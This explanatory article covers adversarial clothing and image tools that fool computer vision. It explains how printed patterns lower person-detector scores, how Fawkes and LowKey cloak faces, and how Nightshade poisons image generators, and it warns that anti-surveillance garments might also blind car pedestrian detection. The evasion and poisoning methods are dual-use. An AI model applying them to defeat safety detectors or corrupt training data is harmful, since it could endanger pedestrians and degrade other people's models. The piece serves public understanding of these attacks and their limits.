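# Protective Clothing and Image Tools That Fool AI, and the Safety Systems They May Also Fool

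## How can a pattern make an AI system miss a person?

Adversarial clothing is printed with a design, called an adversarial pattern, that causes computer-vision software to misread the wearer. The pattern comes from a computation or a search, and people wear it mostly to avoid automated surveillance. It is one kind of protective perturbation, which is a change to clothing, an object or an image, made by or for the person it protects, that causes an AI system to err. Edits to photographs that defeat face recognition are another kind.

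Some cars use cameras to detect people, as surveillance systems do. Someone might buy a patterned shirt to avoid detection by a street camera, then wear it across a road as a car approaches. The car's automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision, relies on a camera. Each camera's images go to a person detector, a model that marks where people are in an image without identifying them. The shirt may keep its wearer out of the street camera's log, but if it also fools the car's detector while the driver is looking elsewhere, the car may not brake. Research papers call the shirt an "attack" and its wearer an "attacker", terms from computer security that apply whatever the motive.

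### From pixels to a list of people

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes this grid through many layers of filters and produces a coarser grid. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the last to much more abstract ones. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes an early pattern made to fool person detectors. It targeted YOLOv2, from a popular family of fast detectors named YOLO, for "You Only Look Once". YOLOv2's output grid is 32 times coarser than the image, and each cell proposes five candidate boxes. An image 416 pixels on a side therefore yields 13 × 13 cells and 845 candidates, most of which contain no object.

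Each candidate has a position, a width, a height and some scores. YOLOv2 gives one score for whether the box contains any object, and a class score for each thing the object might be, such as a person, a dog or a bus. Some later versions multiplied the object score by the class score. Many recent detectors drop the object score and use the highest class score alone, according to *Confidence*, a glossary page from Ultralytics, the company behind the newer YOLO models. Either way, each candidate gets a single detection score between 0 and 1.

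The software then discards every candidate box that scores below a cut-off, called the threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes those that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box. Engineers call this second step non-maximum suppression. YOLO26, released in January 2026, skips it because the model learns during training to output one box per object (Chakrabarty, 2026, *YOLO26*).

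Having so many candidate boxes makes a detector harder to fool than a program that puts one label on a whole picture. If a pattern spoils the best box around a person, overlap removal keeps the next best. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out that a person disappears only when every overlapping candidate fails at once, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. Even without the overlap step, a detector misses a person only if no box on that person ends up above the threshold.

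### How a print lowers the score

A detector recognises people using millions of numerical settings rather than a definition of a person. Training adjusts these settings until the model's boxes match the labelled boxes in a large set of example photographs. The detector's score measures how well some pixels fit the regularities in those photographs, which do not normally include people dressed to lower the score. Because the score is calculated with ordinary arithmetic, anyone with a copy of the model can work out whether slightly changing the colour at each point of a print would raise or lower it. One such change has almost no effect, but thousands that each lower the score can together make the detector miss a person.

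A human onlooker can still recognise the wearer as a person from their head, hands, legs and walk. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this gap in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, noting that the model's answer changes while people still recognise the object. The print can be conspicuous, because a passer-by will still see a person in a loud shirt. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, separated two well-known adversarial designs into coarse and fine detail and found much stronger contrast at nearly every scale than in ordinary pieces of photographs.

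Covering the torso makes a person somewhat harder to detect, but most of the pattern's effect comes from its particular arrangement of colours. Wu and colleagues tested this by digitally placing different rectangles on people in photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that combines results across all detection thresholds and is higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. YOLOv2 scored 63.6 on the untouched pictures, 48.0 with a plain grey rectangle, 43.4 with a crop of a Seurat painting that looks rather like the computed pattern, and 10.7 with the computed pattern itself. When the researchers printed the pattern as a poster and held it upside down, it worked poorly.

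The search for such an arrangement is an optimisation problem. In words: choose the pattern that makes the highest person score as low as possible, on average, over random changes of angle, size and light. In symbols:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{I,t}\left[\max_{i}\, s_i\big(I \oplus t(P)\big)\right]$$

Here *P* is the pattern, *I* is a photograph of people, and *t* is a random change in the pattern's angle, size and lighting. The expression *I* ⊕ *t*(*P*) is the photograph with the changed pattern laid over the person. The detector gives candidate box *i* the score *s<sub>i</sub>*. The maximum takes the score of the box most likely to reveal the wearer, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over many photographs and changes. The detector stays fixed while the pattern is adjusted.

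Averaging over random changes allows a pattern to work on a physical object. Earlier altered images tended to stop working once the camera shifted a little. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method and used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. Out of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled the object a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. The more kinds of change a design must survive, the larger the alteration has to be, which partly explains why adversarial clothes are so conspicuous.

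Patterns work less well in the physical world than in digital images. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by dressing printed photographs of people in printed patches, then photographed them. Although the dolls closely reproduced the digital scenes, the patches did only slightly better on them than on full-size posters. The researchers attributed most of the loss to the camera's pixelation, processing and compression rather than to creases or cloth.

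### One score, two thresholds

Suppose a detector gives the shopper a score of 0.90 in a plain shirt and 0.30 in the patterned one. A surveillance system with a threshold of 0.50 would discard the box scored 0.30 and miss the shopper. A braking system that runs the same detector with a threshold of 0.10 would keep the box and detect the shopper, as would a system using YOLO26's default threshold of 0.25.

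Published success rates should therefore be read alongside their thresholds. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4. With their best pattern pasted onto photographs, YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% with a patch of random noise. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed people in printed clothes and counted a success whenever no box scoring above 0.5 matched the wearer. Our shopper at 0.30 would count as a success in that test. Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so for the same model and images, the success rate at 0.10 can't be higher than the rate at 0.5.

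A low threshold does not solve the problem, because the optimisation can push a person's score below 0.30. In the digital half of their study, Zhang and colleagues rendered clothes on a simulated body. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an average precision of 88.5 when the clothes carried a random texture and 0.03 when they carried the computed one. Average precision covers the whole range of thresholds, so a lower threshold would have detected very few of those wearers without also producing many false alarms.

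False alarms are also a problem. *Confidence Score* (Wenkel, Alhazmi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that cannot do its job because it keeps entering a safe state for harmless obstacles. The paper also criticizes other papers for often omitting the threshold, and notes that their code frequently uses values below 0.25 and sometimes below 0.05. Ultralytics advises users to lower the threshold where a miss has serious consequences, as in warehouse safety, and to raise it where false alarms annoy people. Choosing a threshold for a car is harder, and the score alone is not enough to decide it. A score of 0.30 does not mean a 30% chance of being right unless someone has calibrated the model against its real hit rate, and the same score from two detectors does not mean the same thing.

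### Evasion, poisoning and transfer

The shirt is an example of evasion, which means fooling a trained model through its input. The model itself does not change, so the detector works normally again when the wearer changes clothes. Poisoning means changing the data a model will learn from, so that the trained model makes errors, possibly in situations that have nothing to do with the person who changed the data. NIST places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. Some tools that artists use against image generators are poisoning tools, and they could affect a safety system in a quite different way from the shirt.

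The formula above requires access to a particular detector. Someone who buys the clothing does not know which detector a street camera uses, let alone which one a car uses, so the pattern has to work on models other than the one it was made against. This is called transfer, and it is possible because models trained for the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between "person" and "not a person".

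How well a pattern made against one detector works on another varies a great deal. Thys and colleagues reported that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Wu and colleagues had more success with a YOLOv2 pattern, which cut one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5 in average precision. A pattern made against that version was less effective on YOLOv3, cutting its average precision from 81.6 to 40.2, compared with 65.6 for a grey rectangle. These are all digital results.

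Success rates can vary even more between models when the clothes are real. One outfit that Zhang and colleagues designed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN succeeded in 96% of the filmed images on that model, but in only 5% on a version hardened by training on deliberately altered images. The team then designed a new outfit against several models at once, including the hardened one, and it succeeded on the hardened model 65% of the time. I think the hardening protects against clothes designed without using that model, which is a real but limited benefit.

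### Finding a person and naming one

Detecting a person is a separate task from face recognition, which matches a face to a known identity, and different tools defeat each. NIST's taxonomy includes printed eyeglass frames that hide the wearer's identity from face recognition or make it mistake the wearer for someone else. A person detector can still detect the wearer's body. Wu and colleagues' shirt patterns can hide a person from a person detector but leave the face uncovered, so a separate system that looks for faces could still identify the wearer.

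The difference matters a lot for road safety because a braking system must detect a pedestrian and roughly locate them, but doesn't need to identify them. Someone who objects only to being identified can, in principle, choose a tool that doesn't interfere with detection. But tracking software also starts with detection, so someone who doesn't want to be counted or followed would have to avoid the same detection that the car relies on.

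The conflict exists because surveillance and driving use the same kinds of model. Both need to find people of any build and in any clothes, often half hidden, so a model that has learned to do this in one setting is useful in the other. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes a general-purpose detector trained on two large collections of pictures, mainly from the web and surveillance cameras, and tested on CityPersons, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. It missed 12.8% of the reasonably visible pedestrians, averaged over different rates of false alarm. The same type of detector trained on CityPersons itself missed 11.2%. That is a small gap for a model that had never trained on CityPersons, although one of the two collections did contain some driving images.

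Ultralytics markets its YOLO models for both site security and driver assistance. When a street camera and a car use the same type of model, it is plausible, but not certain, that a pattern that fools one would also fool the other, because their detectors may still differ.

A car may also combine many frames and several sensors before it acts, so engineers distinguish a model-level failure, where one model gives a wrong output, from a system-level failure, where the whole machine takes a wrong action. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested a pattern on a simulated pedestrian's shirt that biased a car's vision model towards detecting a stop sign. In ten runs with a single pedestrian, the car never stopped in response to the pattern. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and kept pace with the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs. Because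 the pattern created a false stop sign rather than hiding a person, the experiment doesn't show whether a car would brake for someone whose clothing hides them from its detector.

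## What do anti-surveillance garments do, and how well do they work?

Anti-surveillance garments interfere with the software that analyzes camera footage, but the wearer still appears in the footage. The earliest designs interfered with face detection, and in 2019 researchers began trying to hide the whole person from the software. Recent papers report success rates above 80%, although each team measures success differently. There is much less evidence that the garments on sale work.

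### From face paint to printed cloth

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. It used make-up and hairstyles to hide faces from a common face detector of the time. The detector scored an image in 20 to 25 stages, relying on dark areas around the eyes, a stable nose bridge, symmetry and shadow under the nose. Harvey reversed the dark and light areas so that a face was likely to fail one of the stages. He describes CV Dazzle as the first documented camouflage to defeat a computer-vision algorithm. The looks were designed for one kind of detector, and in 2020 he created new ones to use against neural networks.

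His HyperFace pattern applied the idea to cloth instead of skin. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can this clothing defeat face recognition software?* showed a prototype in January 2017. The print contains many face-like shapes that act as decoys for the software.

In 2019 Thys and colleagues showed that a computed patch could hide a whole person from detection software, at least when the person held it up on cardboard. Cloth is harder because it wrinkles. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by simulating wrinkles when they computed a T-shirt print. The trade publication Biometric Update described a test in which the wearer walked towards a phone camera for five to ten seconds. The shirt fooled the detectors YOLOv2 63% of the time and Faster R-CNN 52% of the time.

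Both designs worked well only when the print faced the camera, because a camera at the side sees just a distorted slice of it. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues largely solved this problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* with a texture that covers the entire garment. They trained a network to generate patterns of any size, then searched for a repeating unit whose opposite edges join up. During the search they tested random crops, including crops across the joins, so that any piece of cloth the camera saw would lower the person score.

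Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly in a circle two metres from a camera. Over the full turn, YOLOv2's average precision was 99.5 out of 100 with the 2019 patch, which hid almost nobody, and 35.9 with the new texture. Garments with more cloth worked much better. Averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the detector missed the wearer of a dress in 89% of frames, a T-shirt in 77% and a skirt in 29%. The texture was weaker from the side, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't transfer very well from one detector to another.

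### What the newest designs achieve

A person walking past a camera appears in hundreds of frames, and a single detection may be enough to log them. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore designed a shirt, trousers and hat to work over whole walking sequences. They simulated a man walking in clothes that swing and crease, and viewed him from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. A surveillance camera might have that view, but a car's camera would not. For each sequence, they minimised a weighted sum of the detector's scores:

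$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,c_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma c_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{\gamma c_k}}$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the score for the wearer in frame *t*, and *γ*, which the team set to 2, controls how much extra weight high-scoring frames get. With that setting, a frame scoring 0.9 counts about five times as much as one scoring 0.1, so the search concentrates on the frames most likely to reveal the wearer.

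Zhou and colleagues measure success as the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, either because the score is below 0.3 or because the box barely overlaps the person. In 200 clips of the real clothes, the rate was 86.2% on YOLOv3, the model they had designed the clothes to fool, and between 62.8% and 84.1% on four others. Even at 86.2%, the detector would still find the wearer in about 35 of the 250 frames in ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second.

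The wearer stayed hidden from beginning to end in only 39.6% of the clips. Without the hat, that figure fell to 12.5%, and the share of frames in which the wearer went undetected fell to 61.7%. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the head is a dominant cue that a person is present, which suggests that a T-shirt alone would work less well.

Most of these prints are conspicuous to people. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one hidden in a shirt that normally looks plain black. The shirt's outer layer is a dye that turns transparent at about 30 °C. The dye covers the computed pattern, a heating pad that runs off a power bank, and fabric that insulates the wearer. When the wearer turns on the heat, the pattern appears within 50 seconds. The warm pad also shows up on thermal cameras, so the researchers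 computed its shape to fool infrared detectors. Because the dye changes at such a low temperature, a hot day might reveal the pattern by accident.

For this shirt, success means the fall in the number of people detected:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{N_{\text{clean}}-N_{\text{patch}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a detector finds 100 people without the pattern and 20 with it, the pattern's success rate is 80%. Long and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and report a success rate above 80% in physical trials, which they filmed in places such as a lift, a shopping mall and a street. They also pasted patterns onto standard sets of photographs. The success rates were 80% to 89% on one infrared set, depending on the detector, but 38% to 54% on one visible-light set.

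Real shirts did better than pasted patterns in visible light, which is surprising because Wu and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that Long and colleagues made shirts only from the ten patterns that had done best digitally. The shirt worked up to about 35 degrees from a direct view. Beyond 30 metres it became less effective in visible light, though it still worked in infrared.

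Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tried to make a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. Their program shapes 76 small tiles of coloured blotches and chooses one for each square of a grid covering a shirt and trousers. It adjusts the shapes and the layout together to lower the person score. On average, the detectors missed 86.2% of people in computer-made scenes. Zhou and colleagues reported the same figure for filmed frames, but the two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the outfits.

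The camouflage worked less well at longer distances. In digital tests, its success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage, the control, rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, presumably because detectors miss people more often at longer distances, whatever they wear. The computed design's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

Much of the effect comes from covering more of the body. On YOLOv5, a single copy of the 2019 patch succeeded 12.6% of the time, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the patch across the whole outfit, it succeeded 62.1% of the time. Hu and colleagues' texture, repeated in the same way, reached 96.9%, close to AdvTiles' 97.5%. On this evidence, AdvTiles' main advance is that it looks more ordinary. On camera, the printed clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time from most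 angles.

Physical tests in this field have often been small. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised papers for calling attacks "real world" after minimal physical testing and giving few details about the people involved. Hu and colleagues give those details, but their three wearers were all aged 21 to 26. Zhou and colleagues simulated a man of standard size. Neither study shows how well the designs would work on a child or someone using a wheelchair.

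### The garments on sale

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, started the noRecognition project after he considered going to a protest and worried that cameras could track who attended. He described his method to Wilmore (2026) in *No Recognition*. He starts with images of people in plain clothes, swaps in a generated pattern and measures how the detection software responds. If the software still finds the person, his system changes the pattern and tries again.

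The search involved about 31 million tests, according to the technology site TechSpot. Almost all of them were digital. In June 2026 Swearingen was still working mostly in simulation and hoped to try the patterns on real cameras soon.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of Swearingen's research page, lists the 11 systems he tests against: five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. TechSpot reports that his patterns can defeat all 11, but in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten each model individually and is still searching for one pattern that works on many at once.

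One of the person detectors came from a surveillance camera already in use. According to hamradio.my, patterns covering the whole garment hid the wearer from it in 148 of 240 simulated tests (61.7%). Swearingen compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, which separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body.

The first public test took place in August 2026 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, where Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and body style. The camera recorded the Toyota but reportedly didn't classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car*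 (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. A test on a rigid car is also poor evidence that a pattern would work on a hoodie, which is much smaller and folds as its wearer moves.

Even so, Swearingen's Kickstarter campaign far exceeded its $5,000 goal. By 4 September, the day before it closed, it had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers, according to the blogger rawveg (2026) in *The Camouflage Hoodie*. The range includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter. Swearingen generates a separate pattern for each buyer, so a good result for one person's shirt may not apply to another's. He also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them, which makes those patterns harder for outsiders to check.

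In Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras outside the Kottbusser Tor subway station. He starts with a random pattern, then rotates, flips or recolours parts of it, checking YOLO's confidence score for "person" after each change. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the journalist Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera running detection software. The box labelled "PERSON" disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he pulled it away. A shirt held up to the lens is an easier case than one worn by somebody walking past.

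Cap_able, an Italian fashion company, also tests its clothes on YOLO. According to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, the clothes are meant to make a camera system identify the wearer as something else, such as a giraffe or a teddy bear.

The makers acknowledge their garments' limits. Swearingen told Wilmore, "You're still on video; you're still recorded." Weckert told Koebler that he can't promise his shirt works on the Berlin police cameras because he doesn't know what software they run.

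Separate tests are needed to show whether the clothes would fool a car's pedestrian detection. Wilmore, TechSpot, Carscoops and Fast Company Middle East report no warning from Swearingen that his patterns might affect it, and Koebler reports none from Weckert. A warning may exist on a sales page or a label, but people who learn about the clothes from this coverage won't see it. Researchers know that cars use person detectors too. Zhou and colleagues mention autonomous driving in their first sentence, and Wang and colleagues took their background scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset.

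### Are they security theatre?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that these products are "mostly security theater", meaning they make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has grounds to trust the clothes without serious testing, and that even a tested design could stop working when the camera company updates its software.

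His first objection is stronger against the products than against the research. Several teams have filmed people wearing clothes with computed patterns and shown large effects on known detectors, so the basic method works. But the particular garment someone buys usually has no published success rate.

The second objection applies to both. Weckert accepts it and plans to release a new pattern with every new version of YOLO. A surveillance company can also train its model on the patterns themselves. As with Zhang and colleagues' hardened detector, retraining would help only until someone designed new clothes to fool the new model. A wearer may therefore have to keep buying new clothes, with no way of knowing when the old ones stopped working.

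NtechLab, a company that sells face recognition, ran its software on Cap_able's own demonstration video and said it detected every face. NtechLab has a commercial interest in the result, but it did share videos of its software working on people in the clothes. The result undermines any claim that the clothes defeat face recognition in general. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* noted that Cap_able had tested its designs on YOLO, a different kind of algorithm, and NtechLab's test doesn't show that the clothes fail against it.

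Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports a more independent test. The reviewer set up an Imou home security camera to send an alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it with and without each product. The camera sent no alert for any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing or any of the four products from another seller, Yelo Pomelo. The clothes then failed against another program that used a model trained to recognise human poses. Such a model uses the arrangement of the body, much of which remains visible in a printed shirt.

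This was an informal test by one person, but it shows that off-the-shelf clothes can defeat at least one consumer camera, which is more than the word "theater" suggests. The clothes failed against the pose model, though, which supports Schneier's warning about relying on them, since a passer-by can't tell which kind of software a camera is running.

### Why the face can remain recognisable

Face recognition software normally finds a face in the image, crops the picture to it, converts the crop into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored ones. A shirt lies mostly or entirely outside the crop, so its print is unlikely to change the numbers. The print may reduce a person detector's score for how likely it is that someone is present to almost nothing, but the face recognition software doesn't use that score.

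Altering a small part of the face might not help much either. Borsukiewicz (2026) notes that modern algorithms use information from the entire face and still work well when someone obscures its most important pixels.

Some systems, however, may search for faces only inside the boxes that a person detector has already drawn, so hiding the person would also hide the face. A neck gaiter can also cover part of the face, regardless of the pattern printed on it. Swearingen told Wilmore that some of his patterns make the software miss the face but still detect the person, while others make it miss the person entirely.

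Buyers who confuse detection (noticing a person) with recognition (identifying them) may easily choose the wrong tool. Swearingen says he wants to stop a system from reporting that "Jim walked by at 11", which requires hiding Jim's identity but not his presence. The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer also tried Reflectacles, glasses that block, absorb or reflect the infrared light some cameras use to map faces. They had the opposite effect to the clothes. The reviewer's iPhone could no longer recognise its owner, but the home camera still detected a human. The glasses might do nothing against a face-recognition camera that uses only visible light.

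## How do image cloaks and artists' poisoning tools work, and can they reach a safety system?

Image cloaks and poisoning tools edit picture files before their owners post them, whereas clothes and glasses change what a camera films. The edits are meant to make the pictures less useful to anyone who collects them. Four tools from university researchers cover the main methods. Fawkes and LowKey cloak faces against face recognition, Glaze hides an artist's style from image generators, and Nightshade damages generators that train on the treated pictures.

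A car's software responds to what its cameras film on the street, so an edited picture could affect its braking only by getting into the software's training data, which is unlikely. Edited pictures can reach content filters and searches for missing people more easily because those systems work on picture files directly.

All four tools exploit feature vectors, the lists of numbers into which face-recognition software converts faces. Image generators use feature vectors too. Pictures that the software treats as alike have vectors that are close together. Changing many pixels by barely noticeable amounts can move a picture's vector a long way, and the tools differ mainly in where they move it.

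### Cloaking a face

Fawkes came out of the University of Chicago in 2020. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a user, Alice, who wants to share photos without helping a company to build a model that recognises her. The program first picks a stranger. It draws some people at random from a public collection of faces and selects the one whose average vector is least like those of Alice's photos. It then pairs each of her photos with one of the stranger and adjusts her pixels until the two vectors are close:

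$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here *x* is Alice's photo, *x<sub>T</sub>* is the stranger's, *δ* is the cloak, *Φ* turns a picture into its vector, and *ρ* limits how visible the cloak may be. Alice has to do the last step herself, by keeping uncloaked photos offline and removing her name from any that friends post.

A model that trains on the cloaked photos learns to connect Alice's name with the wrong vectors. When a street camera later films her real face, the model computes a different vector and gives the name of the person whose vectors are nearest. Unlike a patterned shirt, Fawkes is therefore a poisoning tool. It introduces the error during training, so Alice doesn't have to alter her face on the street.

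To test it on commercial services, the team uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then asked each service to identify 32 ordinary photos of the same person. With the strongest cloaks, all three services failed every time. A weaker version prevented identification every time on Microsoft, 34% of the time on Amazon and never on Face++.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, January 2021) argues that Fawkes assumes the wrong kind of system. Large face-recognition services usually keep a gallery of known faces and search it for the vectors closest to that of each new photo, called the probe, rather than training a model on each person's photos. LowKey spoils the gallery entries by moving each photo's vector as far as possible from its original position, rather than toward a stranger's, while a penalty keeps the picture looking natural. Because outsiders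 don't know which model a service runs, LowKey computes the change against four models at once. It also checks the change on a slightly blurred copy, so that simple smoothing won't undo it.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on a standard set of celebrity photos, cloaking the gallery pictures of 100 people. They counted how often the service's top match was the right person and, for Amazon, also how often the right person appeared in the top 50.

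| How often the service found the right person | Uncloaked photos | Photos cloaked with Fawkes | Photos cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes figures are far worse than those the Fawkes team reported. Cherepanova and colleagues were testing a rival's tool, but their test was also harder and more realistic, with many more people and, for Amazon, many unrelated faces in the gallery. The top-50 row matters because police often review a list of candidates instead of relying on a single answer. By that measure, Fawkes gave its users almost no protection from Amazon's service.

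### Hiding a style and poisoning a word

Image generators created a different problem by making an artist's style easy to copy. Someone can fine-tune a general-purpose generator, or train it a little further, on as few as 20 of an artist's works. In less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, it learns to produce new pictures in that style. In response, the Chicago group worked with professional artists to develop Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, *Glaze*, 2023).

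Face cloaks did badly at protecting an artist's style, even when the edits were highly visible. A face recogniser's vector mostly describes identity, but a generator's vector also has to describe objects, positions and colours so that the generator can rebuild the picture. A cloak that alters all of these at once uses up its small allowance of visible change on features unrelated to style.

Glaze gets around this by making a second version of each picture. It chooses a target style clearly different from the artist's own, and a style-transfer program repaints the artwork in that style. A charcoal portrait might become an oil painting like Van Gogh's. Glaze uses this version only as a guide, adjusting the original's pixels until its vector approaches the repainted version's, just as Fawkes moves Alice towards the stranger. Both versions show the same face in the same pose, so nearly all of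 the difference between them is style.

The team asked artists to judge the results. With Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, 94.3% of ratings for current artists called the protection successful, compared with 4.6% without Glaze. Glaze also worked fairly well for artists who adopted it late. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, the figure was still 87.2%.

Nightshade is meant to harm the generator. A generator learns what "dog" means from pictures whose captions mention dogs, and in *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) try to corrupt that connection. They choose a word, such as "dog", and something else for the generator to draw instead, such as a cat. They collect pictures and captions that strongly represent the word, and have a generator make typical pictures of the substitute. They then alter each dog picture until its vector resembles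 that of a cat picture. A person still sees a dog that matches the caption, so a quick check finds nothing wrong. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs begins to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed to control close to 20% of the training set, which seems impractical for a generator trained on billions of pictures. Corrupting a single prompt takes far fewer samples, because only a small fraction of those pictures relate to any one word. About 100 poisoned samples were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version.

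The damage also spread to related words, which a generator represents in similar ways. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons, for example. The effect was weaker for words less closely related to the poisoned one. Because the damage spreads, an artist can't confine it to one word, and blocking that word alone won't repair a company's generator. Poisoning many unrelated words degraded the generator more broadly.

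### How long the protection lasts

Once somebody has downloaded a cloaked picture, its owner can't improve the cloak on that copy, but the downloader can wait for a better model. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) bases its case against face cloaks on this asymmetry. Clothing reverses it, because the camera company commits to its software and the wearer can respond with a new pattern.

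They found that both tools already failed against some recent face-recognition models. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate on only one model, the one it was built to fool. An April 2021 update worked on several more but failed on MagFace, a face-recognition model published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed on a recogniser that the researchers adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text and appeared in the same month as LowKey.

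Updating the cloak didn't protect people who had already posted photos with the old version. The new Fawkes cloak could completely fool one model when used alone, but when half of a person's photos carried the old cloak and half the new one, that model made errors only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked photo also weakened the protection considerably. The Fawkes team had foreseen part of this problem and reported success rates above 80% with half of the photos uncloaked, if the user created an extra, fake identity. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that such measures can't help people whose ordinary photos are already online, which is most people.

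A company that doesn't want to wait can use the free cloaking tools to make its own cloaked photos and train on them. In tests, this cut the error rate for cloaked users from 55–77% to no more than the average user's. The researchers also trained a detector that identified cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a cloak could draw attention to the person using it. They tested curated photos with one cloaking user at a time, which may have made the company's job easier than it would be in practice.

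*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) extended the same argument to art by testing Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze's protection weakened when the researchers fine-tuned the generator with a different standard program from the one the Glaze team had used, even though they had not yet tried to defeat it. Ordinary image-processing software then removed much of the remaining protection. The researchers imitated ten artists, using 18 protected pictures from each, and asked online workers to compare the results with imitations made from unprotected art. The researchers concluded that anyone could easily bypass all three tools.

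Those judges were not artists. Most artists were reluctant to help with a study of the tools' weaknesses. An artist might notice flaws that a casual viewer would miss, but Hönig and colleagues argue that casual viewers are also potential customers, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost the artist money.

Glaze's makers confirmed that the method significantly affected their first version and had some effect on the second. They also argued that it removes detail along with the cloak, which damages faces and textured work most, and they released version 2.1 with changes to resist it. They had responded similarly to an earlier removal method in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), reporting several limitations they found when they ran that method's original code.

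The two sides disagree most about whether a breakable tool is worth having. Hönig and colleagues say that it gives artists a false sense of security. Glaze's makers compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers keep finding ways past them, and say that artists will treat their pictures again when an update appears. Unlike an antivirus update, which protects a computer from then on, treating a picture again does nothing to the copies that people have already saved. Glaze can still make imitation harder for a year or two, which may be enough to protect some commissions, but that is a poor reason to post work that an artist would otherwise have kept offline.

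By 2025 the two tools for artists had together been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. That August, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that learns to recognize the tools' edits from examples anyone can produce. The system detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and could then remove the edits. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the edits being regular and simpler in structure than the artworks, which lets a program learn to separate the two.

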